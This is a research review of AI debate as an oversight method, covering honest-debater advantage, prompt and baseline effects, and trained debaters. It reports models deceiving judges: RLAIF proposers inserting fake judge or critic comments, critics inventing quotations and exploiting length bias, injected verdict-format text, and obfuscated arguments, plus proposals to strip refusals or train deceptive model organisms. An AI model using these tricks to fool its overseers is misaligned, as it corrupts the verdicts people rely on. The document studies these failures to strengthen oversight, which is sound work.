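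If researchers abandon every setting in which consultancy does well, the published studies will mostly come from settings where it does badly, and debate's lead will look larger than it is. Abandoning this setting is easier to defend because the transcripts show debaters changing sides and contradicting themselves, which is evidence beyond the scores that the test failed.

More skilled dishonest debaters would not have solved every problem with the experiment. Without an outside check, a capable dishonest debater could invent consistent rules for Python that sound plausible to someone who has never programmed. Judges could guard against this by searching the web, but they rarely did, and some searched only for the name of a variable. A reader of the postmortem suggested that judges could ask both debaters what to search for.

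### Is the truth easier to argue?

Debate depends on honest debaters having an advantage. Khan and colleagues calculated two Elo ratings for each of the 20 debaters in their tournament, one for matches in which it argued for the correct answer and one for matches in which it argued for the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and the difference was larger for stronger debaters. Both results held with three different judges.

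This difference translates directly into the judge's accuracy. If a debater's honest rating is *E*<sub>C</sub> and its dishonest rating is *E*<sub>I</sub>, the model behind the ratings predicts that the honest side wins a debate between two copies of that debater with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>I</sub> − *E*<sub>C</sub>)/400)).

An honest advantage of 100 Elo points corresponds to 64% judge accuracy, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. Finding that the honest advantage grows with debater strength is therefore almost the same as finding that stronger debaters make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested the two on separate sets of questions, so the second result is a useful repetition, but it isn't independent evidence of a different kind.

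The trend was less clear with human judges. Khan and colleagues ran an extra experiment on 32 questions with two weaker debaters, one built on Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and one on GPT-3.5 (rated −60). People were less accurate with both than with GPT-4-Turbo (rated 141). But their accuracy was about the same with the two weaker debaters, even though those were further apart in rating than Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. People and model judges probably find different arguments persuasive.

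Consultancy showed the opposite trend. When Khan and colleagues picked the most persuasive argument from a larger set of samples, consultants with the wrong answer improved more than those with the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. They suggest that chat models already argue well for the truth and badly for falsehoods, so selection can improve the false arguments more. Selection didn't favour the dishonest side in debate, presumably because an opponent could quote what a misleading argument left out.

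Kenton and colleagues found that all five of their debaters had an advantage when arguing honestly. This advantage grew slightly with debater strength on the hidden-text tasks but showed no clear trend on closed tasks. The link between strength and the judge's accuracy was also weaker, so they concluded that the earlier finding may not hold well outside QuALITY.

On closed tasks, the advantage may mostly come from what the judge already knows. If a judge ignored the debaters and was right 75% of the time, whoever had the correct answer would win 75% of debates. Every debater would then have an honest advantage of about 190 points, however well it argued, and all the debaters would have similar overall ratings. That is close to the pattern Kenton and colleagues report, so their closed-task result is weak evidence that truth is easier to argue.

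#### Honesty training or better evidence?

Commercial models may win more often when they argue for the truth because their training makes them poor liars, in which case the advantage would disappear with a debater that lies well. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, and Kenton and colleagues warn that honesty training may have hampered their dishonest debaters. The flat debater ratings that Engels and colleagues measured on TruthfulQA could also be affected by reluctance to lie. Their method assumes that both debaters try their best to win, but a stronger model could be a better debater and a more reluctant liar.

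Honesty training can't be the whole explanation on QuALITY. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, who had no such training and were good at lying when they acted as consultants, yet the honest side won 84% of debates. That is an advantage of about 290 points on the scale above. The honest debater could quote the story, and a program verified the quotations, which probably explains much of the advantage.

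Honest human debaters did less well on questions that depend on reasoning. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates that Barnes and Christiano ran at OpenAI, mostly about physics questions with surprising answers. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could say with confidence which step was wrong. These are called obfuscated arguments, and they are a serious problem for debate because an honest debater who is capable and correct can still fail to show the judge a flaw.

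#### Lying without a false statement

All these experiments treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar. Carro and colleagues, who ran the 2025 experiment on questions of opinion, object that a debater lies only if it believes its claim is false. A debater that believes a wrong answer may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one.

Carro and colleagues tried to measure four models' beliefs before the debates by asking them 300 opinion questions, five times each, and then asking reworded versions. They dropped every question on which any model changed its position, which left 145. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for their own position than against it, and the researchers took this as support for the claim that lying is harder.

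That conclusion is doubtful because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually picked the same side of a question no matter which debater argued for it. If the judge shares most of the debaters' opinions, a debater that argues for its own view is usually also arguing for the judge's.

A second measurement also points the other way. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the arguments against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and attacked the opponent more. The models evidently didn't hold back when they argued against their own opinions, so their reluctance to lie may apply mostly to questions of fact rather than opinion.

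*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that in panels of similar models, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. This may not count against the honest debater's advantage, because the participants were judges discussing a verdict rather than debaters with assigned answers. The paper also notes that judges given a false belief may have held on to their instructions more firmly.

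### When the honest debater is wrong

On hard questions, the debater with the correct answer may not know why it is correct, or may believe the other answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 16% of closed questions wrong when it answered alone. On those questions, the debater labeled honest had to defend an answer that the model thought was false, while the one labeled dishonest could argue sincerely.

The honest debater may then concede too. Suppose the dishonest debater concedes in 20% of debates, the honest one concedes in 10%, and the judge is right in 60% of the rest. If the judge always believes a concession, its accuracy is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 62%. The effects of the two kinds of concession nearly cancel out, so the score is close to the 60% from debates in which neither side conceded. Researchers would have to read or automatically label the transcripts to notice the concessions.

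The New York pilots show how narrow the usable range of questions can be. Claude 3 Opus would not argue against an answer it knew was right, and on questions hard enough for it to argue for the wrong answer, it also made mistakes about the right one. QuALITY largely avoids this problem because both debaters can read the story, which contains material for both sides.

A weak honest debater does more harm if judges expect good refutations. Michael and colleagues hoped that, as debaters and judges improved, a judge could treat the lack of a refutation as proof of a claim. If the honest debater often misses flaws, that inference leads the judge to believe false claims.

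### Helpful-only debaters and other remedies

The remedy researchers mention most is a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse requests or be honest. Khan and colleagues expected such models to debate better on exam questions, and Kenton and colleagues wanted to repeat their study with one. In 2024, a member of Khan's team said that no leading developer offered one to outside researchers. The team had tried the base version of GPT-4, which has no honesty training, but it also has no training in following instructions and could hardly do the task.

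Researchers may be able to get an open model to defend wrong answers by removing its refusals. A reader of the *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* pointed out that altering a model's internal activity can nearly eliminate refusals without further training. The author replied that the models would need training anyway to argue well enough. This matches the first pilot, in which GPT-4 Turbo mostly agreed to defend the wrong output but argued for it poorly.

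The author proposed training models to deceive. Safety researchers already build "model organisms", models that they deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it, and a persuasive liar would be a useful one for debate. Khan and colleagues had trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on transcripts of human debates, but it still couldn't produce compelling arguments. Training debaters on a judge's verdicts is a more direct way to get capable liars, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* mentions work from 2026 in which debaters trained this way learned to exploit the judge.

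Researchers don't seem to have published a direct test of helpful-only debaters in 2025 or 2026. The two experiments by Carro and colleagues and the debates about COVID-19 all used ordinary commercial models and mainly changed the task and the prompts. In a direct test, two versions of one model, with and without honesty training, would debate the same questions before the same judge. If the judge's accuracy fell from 80% to 70% with the helpful-only version, some of the honest debater's usual advantage would come from the model's reluctance to lie. Detecting a drop of that size would take about 300 questions per version.

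Letting debaters choose their sides, as in the 2018 proposal, avoids the problem. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose partly so that training would not explicitly teach models to deceive.

Elasky and colleagues returned to this idea by letting the critic agree with the proposer, whereas in the usual protocol the critic gains only by attacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* went further and rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether or not the proposer was right.

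Debaters don't concede in these designs because no model has to defend an answer it rejects. The designs mostly measure how well a judge catches a model's sincere mistakes, since no model is told to lie. Testing debate against a system that hides what it knows still requires a debater that can lie well.

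## How much do prompts, rounds and the choice of baseline change the result?

Two teams using the same models and questions can get different results because each team writes its own prompts, sets the number of rounds and chooses the baseline. Many of these choices barely change the judge's accuracy, but a new judge prompt has halved debate's lead, and using a different kind of consultancy as the baseline has reversed it.

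### Two prompts for one judge

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy under two judge prompts, using the same models and programming problems. Qwen3.5-122B proposed and criticised the programs, and Qwen3.5-35B judged them. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 macro-F1 points under one prompt and by 7.3 under a simpler one.

The original prompt had four blocks of extra instructions. They told the judge to work through an example before deciding, to treat the proposer's defence of its own program as biased, to find a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and to lean towards accepting if still in doubt.

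The researchers began to suspect these instructions after reading debates in which both debaters thought a program was correct, but the judge accepted it on the opening statements and rejected it after the full debate. The judge tended to invent its own failing inputs, often because it made an arithmetic mistake partway through a check. The researchers removed all four blocks and had the judge give new verdicts on the same transcripts. The table shows the macro-F1 scores.

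| What the judge saw | Original prompt | Simpler prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 | +8.5 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | +8.2 |
| Solution and the critic's opening statement | 84.6 | 84.7 | +0.1 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | +1.4 |

Debate's lead shrank because the judge's performance without a critic improved a lot. Elasky and colleagues think the skeptical instructions had led the judge to reject correct programs when it heard only one side. When Qwen3.5-122B was the judge, no score changed by more than 1.5 points.

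The 95% interval for the original gain runs from about 10 to 18 points, so 7.3 lies outside it. The interval accounts only for the choice of questions, and changing the prompt can move the result more than drawing a different sample of questions would. A study that uses a single prompt will therefore look more precise than it is.

Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the safer estimate for this pair, though a third prompt might lower it again. They tried the simpler prompt on the gpt-oss pair, which still gained nothing from debate. They did not rerun the puzzle experiments, so we don't know how much the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there depend on the prompt.

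### Prompts for the debaters

Khan and colleagues started from a stripped-down debater prompt and restored three ingredients one at a time:

- a description of how the judge would score the debate
- a private scratchpad, with advice on what to think about in each round
- a message in which the model repeated the answer it had to defend.

Each of these prompt changes raised Claude 2.1's Elo rating. They mattered less for GPT-4-Turbo, which improved most with the scratchpad. Repeating the answer particularly helped Claude because it reduced concessions.

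The team first tuned its prompts on Claude 2, but some of the improvements did not carry over to GPT-4-Turbo, so it switched to tuning on both models at once. Anyone who reuses a published prompt with a new model may therefore get weaker debaters than the original study had, and could mistake the result for a failure of debate itself.

Kenton and colleagues had a similar problem when they adapted these prompts for other texts. When asked for a "quote", models often looked for something a character had said, so they found nothing to extract from articles without characters. The researchers changed the word to "passage". Without this change, their debates about Wikipedia articles might have contained little evidence, and debate might have seemed to work only on fiction.

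In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the rewording led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions, but it probably changed the judge's accuracy by less than 3 points. Each question produces two consultancies, one honest and one dishonest. If only the dishonest consultants conceded, the change could have raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

### Rounds and rebuttals

More rounds of debate have rarely helped model judges. Khan and colleagues tested up to six rounds on 400 QuALITY questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell sharply after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed about the same. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments because debaters need at least that many to criticise an opponent and then answer the opponent's criticism.

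Consultancy improved with extra rounds. Khan and colleagues think that as the judge asked more questions, it became less inclined to believe the consultant. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore depends on the number of rounds, and would probably have been larger with one round and smaller with six.

Kenton and colleagues cut both protocols from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on any type of task. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compared two turns with four on school maths problems and also found no significant difference.

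In proposer-critic debate, the judge did as well with only the critic's opening statement as with the whole debate. For the three model pairs that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a cheaper protocol for labelling answers, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides.

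Criticism may still be useful. In proposer-critic debate, the critic reads the solution before writing, so its opening statement is already a criticism. In the QuALITY experiments, both debaters write their first arguments at the same time, so a one-round debate contains no replies. Model judges did as well with one round as with a longer exchange, which suggests that replies added little on that task.

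There are two plausible reasons why the extra rounds didn't help. In the theory of debate, more rounds let a judge settle harder classes of problems, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that their maths problems may be too simple for this to matter. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models might learn to use later rounds better if they were trained on debate. We therefore can't conclude much from these results about long debates between trained debaters on hard problems.

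### Picking the most persuasive argument

In the two large 2024 studies, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, best-of-N sampling raised the debaters' Elo ratings. Judges were also more accurate with higher-rated debaters, though this link was weaker in Kenton and colleagues' study. Only Khan and colleagues reported that accuracy rose with best-of-N sampling itself.

In their version, GPT-4-Turbo scored up to 32 candidate arguments without seeing the story, which the judge couldn't see either. It read each candidate next to the same stock reply from the opponent, "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong." The score was the probability GPT-4-Turbo gave to the debater's answer. Almost any argument scores high against this reply. In one published example, the two candidates' scores correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%.

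Kenton and colleagues had the debater model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compare four of its own arguments and pick the most persuasive. They chose this method because they couldn't get probabilities from the model, thought it made more sense to compare the arguments with each other than with a dummy reply, and expected the debater model to be the best judge of persuasiveness. With a single sample instead of four, the judges' accuracy did not fall substantially.

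The difference between the two results could come from several places:

- **Who chooses.** Khan and colleagues used the same model to select arguments and to judge debates. When the base version of GPT-4 selected the arguments instead, the judge was less accurate. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the weaker judges read arguments that a different model had picked. This can't be the whole explanation, because they saw no significant gain with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge either.
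- **How many samples.** Sixteen samples should beat four, but not by much. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 samples won 53% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with four.
- **What the researchers compared.** Kenton and colleagues tested one debater with and without selection. Khan and colleagues measured how accuracy rose with Elo rating across 20 debaters, whose ratings depended mostly on the underlying model. Part of their link between persuasion and accuracy therefore reflects better models rather than better sampling.

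Kenton and colleagues ran the cleaner test of best-of-N itself, but they used too few questions to detect a gain of two or three points. Sampling probably helps judges a little on QuALITY, and there is no good evidence that it helps elsewhere.

Best-of-N sampling widened debate's lead in Khan and colleagues' experiments by lowering the consultancy baseline as well as raising debate's score, because more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. In Fleming's rerun without sampling, consultancy scored 11 points higher than in the original, though with only 40 questions that gap could be chance.

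### Smaller choices

Researchers have also varied the judge's reasoning, the use of examples, the judge's questions and the order of turns.

| Choice | Who tested it | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's reasoning | Kenton and colleagues | Reasoning before the verdict, or an immediate verdict | Reasoning made no difference or lowered accuracy |
| Example debates for the judge | Khan and colleagues | Different numbers of examples | Two to four helped GPT-4-Turbo, by up to 6 points, but GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse |
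| Example debates for the judge | Kenton and colleagues | None or six | No significant improvement |
| Example debates for the debater | Khan and colleagues | None, 8 or 32 | Slightly higher rating with 8, lower with 32 |
| Questions from the judge | Khan and colleagues | Questions after each round, or none | No change for people, lower accuracy for models |
| Questions from the judge | Elasky and colleagues | A pilot with Qwen3.5-122B | No significant effect |
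| Turn order | Kenton and colleagues | Simultaneous or sequential turns | No significant difference |
| Turn order | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Simultaneous or sequential turns | No significant difference |

The results on few-shot examples may differ because Khan and colleagues took their examples from human debates on QuALITY and then tested the judge on the same dataset, so the examples could teach the judge how debates on QuALITY usually go. Kenton and colleagues tested many kinds of task and used six examples, past the point where GPT-4-Turbo had stopped improving.

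The findings on judge reasoning are consistent with the experiment on judge prompts, since one of the four prompt blocks that Elasky and colleagues removed told the judge to work through an example. But they removed all four together, so we can't tell which one caused the harm.

Small effects matter more when researchers can choose among many versions of an experiment. Five choices with two settings each give 32 versions. If all 32 had the same true accuracy and independent errors, with a standard error of 4 points each, the highest-scoring version would on average score about 8 points above its true accuracy. Versions tested on the same questions tend to share errors, so the real excess would be smaller, though not zero.

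Khan and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning their debaters to win rather than to make the judge accurate. They also used new questions for each experiment with human judges.

### Consultants that are wrong half the time

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that debate outperforming standard consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half of the time.

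Fleming's rerun shows how much depends on that half. His judge was right in 97.5% of runs with an honest consultant and 32.5% with a dishonest one. If the consultant is right in a share *p* of runs, the judge's accuracy is

0.975*p* + 0.325(1 − *p*).

| How often the consultant is right | Judge's accuracy with consultancy | Judge's accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| 77% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
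| 88% | 90% | 82.5% |

Debate's accuracy stays the same however often the consultant is right, because both answers always have a defender. On these figures, consultancy does better than debate once the consultant is right more than about 77% of the time. In Kenton and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 88% of the hidden-text questions correctly.

The calculation overstates the judge's accuracy with consultancy, because models make honest mistakes mostly on hard questions, where the judge is also less likely to notice them. But even if the judge caught none of the mistakes, its accuracy with a consultant that is right 88% of the time would be about 86%, still above debate's 82.5%.

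### Letting the model choose its side

Kenton and colleagues compared their own open debate with open consultancy, an idea they credit to a 2024 post by Fabien Roger.

They built the open consultancy and open debate results from existing conversations. They first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the model's assigned answer matched its direct answer. For open debate, they reused the ordinary debates and labelled the debater arguing for the direct answer as the protagonist.

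Every ordinary debate has such a debater, so the judge's overall accuracy should be about the same in open debate as in ordinary debate. Consultancy changes a lot, because the filter removes most of the runs where the consultant was wrong.

The filter reversed the result on hidden-text tasks. Judges had been more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy, but were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On closed tasks, judges were no longer more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The debates were the same in both comparisons, so the change of baseline caused the reversal.

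The judges in open consultancy added very little. They were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their high accuracy came from the consultant. In open debate, judges caught many more of the model's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers.

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline, so their gains can't come from forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not have chosen. A debate also uses more computation than a consultancy, so they tried giving the judge two independent consultants.

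Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems. It raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 by 2.1 points, which could be chance (p = 0.24), and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 5.6 points (p = 0.003). A second model that defends its own answer is evidently not a substitute for a critic.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think judge accuracy is the wrong way to evaluate oversight protocols. They imagine an AI system that chooses which answer to argue for and a judge that always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right just as often. The judge could beat many real protocols on accuracy without supervising the AI.

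They propose to measure how much better a model does when it argues for the truth. Let *p*<sub>T</sub> be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the model has argued for it. Let *p*<sub>F</sub> be the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that one instead. The agent score difference is

log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>.

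If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive difference means honesty earns more than lying. The two probabilities don't have to add to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side we score, so *p*<sub>F</sub> is 1 − *p*<sub>T</sub>. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 76%, the difference is log 0.76 − log 0.24, or about 1.15.

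This measure doesn't require deciding how often a consultant would lie, which standard consultancy sets at 50% and open consultancy leaves to the model. It also makes an unaided judge a usable baseline. A model rewarded for agreeing with such a judge would argue for whatever the judge already believes.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues go further and call the comparison with consultancy in earlier debate experiments incorrect. That seems too strong. In practice, they recommend replacing the logarithms with Brier scores to avoid infinite values, and the formula they print for this simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>F</sub>). The judge's average probability on the correct answer in standard consultancy is ½ + (*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>F</sub>)/2, which depends on the same difference.

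In the example, these are 0.4 and 60%. Both depend only on the gap between *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>F</sub>, in debate as well, so they always rank the protocols in the same order. The logarithmic version can rank them differently. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 also put the judge at 60% on average, but the logarithmic difference is 1.10 instead of 0.29.

Consultancy with assigned answers roughly measures the reward for honesty. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the honest consultant won 8 percentage points more often than the dishonest one, while the gap between honest and dishonest debaters was 52 points. This is strong evidence that the judge's verdicts rewarded honesty more in debate, but it doesn't show that a judge would be more accurate with debate than with an ordinary chat model, which is usually right. Open consultancy is the better baseline for that question.

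### A small test of the new measure

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure, agent score difference, on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and debaters built on three stronger models. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate scored higher than every other protocol, including the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues had found little or no such lead on closed tasks, which included problems from the same dataset. The calculator, the small sample or the choice of judge might explain the difference.

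Consultancy did worse than the judge alone and worse than a protocol in which the judge read a single argument and could not reply. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. On QuALITY, by contrast, Khan and colleagues found that consultancy improved as the judge asked more questions. The two studies also used different judge models, and a judge that cannot read the story has more to gain from questions than one that can do the calculations itself.

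## Do results from prompted debaters hold once debaters are trained?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most of the evidence comes from chat models that were prompted, not trained, to debate. A few studies have trained debaters by rewarding them for winning. These studies support some of the earlier findings, but also show debaters learning to fool the judge in ways that are rare in prompted models.

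### What training adds

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge scores another model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, answers that exploit the mistake become more common too. Researchers call this reward hacking because the score rises without the improvement it should reflect.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems from GSM8K, using verdicts from a judge that had no answer key. No opponent pointed out the models' errors. After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

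Crude tricks can mislead a judge. The NYU Alignment Research Group tested GPT-4-Turbo as a judge by adding text to arguments for the wrong answer. One addition restated the question with the debater's answer, and another copied the format of the judge's verdict and named the debater as the winner. Both raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points.

Best-of-N sampling puts much less pressure on a judge than training does, because it only chooses among arguments that the model already writes. Suppose a model uses a winning trick in one argument out of 10,000. With 16 samples per choice, the trick would be available in only about 16 of every 10,000 choices. Training can reward the trick each time it appears, until the model uses it on almost every question.

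Training also changes what researchers need to measure. Users of a trained model would see its answer but not a debate, so the correctness of that answer matters more than the judge's accuracy.

### Debaters trained on stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. They first trained the model on transcripts of human and GPT-4-Turbo debaters, then used direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers played out the debate from each version and used the judge's final confidence to decide which was better.

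The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. It was not trained on transcripts from the study's own debaters.

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before preference training. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debater (p < 10<sup>−6</sup>). The researchers describe this as the first significant gain from training debaters, since they read Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiment as not having shown one. The judge stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the debaters.

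The researchers also trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent. The judge accepted a consultant's answer 36% of the time before preference training and about half the time afterwards, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

Two stronger versions of consultancy help explain debate's lead. The accuracies in the table are averages over several stages of training.

| Condition | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
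|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, from models trained as consultants | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, from models trained as debaters | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and seven of those points came from hearing both sides. The other two came from the debaters having trained against each other or being able to reply. Replies don't seem to be the reason, because judges were just as accurate after one turn, when neither debater had seen the other's case, as after more turns.

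With one turn, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the models were trained. The judge was about equally accurate with both at the start of training. In the second half, it was significantly more accurate with debaters than with consultants at every stage except the last. The NYU Alignment Research Group reported no significant difference between the two (p = 0.38) in an earlier phase of the project, which relied more on best-of-N sampling and less on training.

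Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before preference training, while consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what a trained consultant quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. When GPT-4o, which none of the models had trained against, judged the same models, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Consultants had apparently learned partly what worked on one particular judge, and training against an opponent seems to have discouraged this in debaters.

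The experiment is a fairly easy test of whether debate still works once debaters are trained. The debaters were probably less capable than their judge, and their only advantage was access to the story. The program that checks quotations also blocked one easy way to cheat. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the result can't show whether training leads a model to choose the honest answer.

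### Solvers and critics trained on mathematics

A team at Google DeepMind removed both the hidden text and the assigned answers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge, which they never updated, solved about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that but soon passed it.

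They compared three protocols:

- **One turn.** The proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. This is ordinary RLAIF.
- **Two turns.** A critic attacks the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, before the judge decides.
- **Three turns.** The proposer also replies to the critic.

The same model plays both proposer and critic. The judge votes eight times on each exchange, and each role's reward is its share of the votes, so if six votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one run that rewarded the model directly for answering correctly, which gave an approximate ceiling.

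With one turn, the judge's scores kept rising while the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With two turns, the proposer did not develop these habits, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was also slightly higher.

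| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, one turn | 72.6% |
| Judge, two turns | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and training on correct answers. That percentage is imprecise because the score for training on correct answers comes from a single run. Sampling error in the 77.3% alone would allow anything from about 35% to 65%. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is truly higher than ordinary RLAIF's, but acknowledges that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

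The stability after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Some of the stability could come from slower training, though, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A one-turn run at the lower rate would help separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic. The difference in the proposer's behaviour late in training suggests that the critic did contribute.

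#### The third turn

A third turn gave no advantage with the standard judge in preliminary runs. The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem alone. With this judge, each added turn, up to three, improved both how well the verdicts matched the truth and the proposer's accuracy. A proposer trained with the weakened judge and three turns was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and two.

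The transcripts suggest why a reply helped. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and in a two-turn debate the proposer had no chance to correct this. When a third turn let the proposer reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

This weakened judge is the same model with less opportunity to think. It probably knows more mathematics than a smaller model would, so the result may not carry over to judges that lack the knowledge to follow a reply.

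### When the critic learns to fool the judge

The word limits on the critic were essential. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Khan and colleagues had suspected that their judge favoured longer arguments. In their experiments this mostly affected ratings, but under training it was enough to ruin the run. The DeepMind team thinks that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless researchers restrict the players.

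Even under the limits, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and picked at ambiguities in the wording of problems. In a post about the study, the team compares the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. On this view, the critic may lie, because only the proposer's first answer matters in the end. The team admits that a short limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error.

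Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a smaller experiment. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the MATH dataset, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but the critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. With a judge equal to the debaters, debate no longer had a clear lead. The published curves come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence that this failure can happen than of the size of the gain.

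The proposer can improve while the judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later, under the critic's attacks, accepts only 20% and 5%. If half the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 57.5%. But correct solutions are now accepted four times as often as wrong ones, so the proposer still has a reason to solve the problem. If the critic wins every debate, the proposer gets no reward for either kind of solution and has nothing to learn from, which may be what happened in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

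The two teams therefore agree that critics learn to exploit the judge, but disagree about whether debate makes reward hacking better or worse overall. To explain the difference, the DeepMind team points to the models' abilities before training. Qwen3 already solved most of the MATH problems, which the team thinks led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens, while the Gemini model still had much to learn about both solving and criticising. The strict word limit probably also contributed to the difference, since DeepMind's critics took over too when they had no such limit. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also trained debaters with reinforcement learning, using a different debate protocol and long-text reasoning tasks. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

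#### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 using best-of-N sampling instead of training. For each of 28 problems in coding, formal proof and abstract puzzles, the group generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It then calculated which solutions would win as selection became stricter. With no critic, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest made the coding answers less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the strongest critiques as well made no measurable difference.

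This suggests that a prompted critic is enough, but in the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, training the proposer against a fixed critic did no better than ordinary RLAIF, and the team concluded that the two must train together. Both results can be right, because a proposer that trains for long enough may learn to beat a fixed critic, whereas best-of-N selection can only pick from solutions written before the contest began. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect a trick that spreads from one question to another. It also tested few problems, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

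### Earlier findings under training

| Finding with prompted models | Result with trained debaters |
|---|---|
| Stronger debaters make judges more accurate on hidden stories | Confirmed, with a gain of 4 points |
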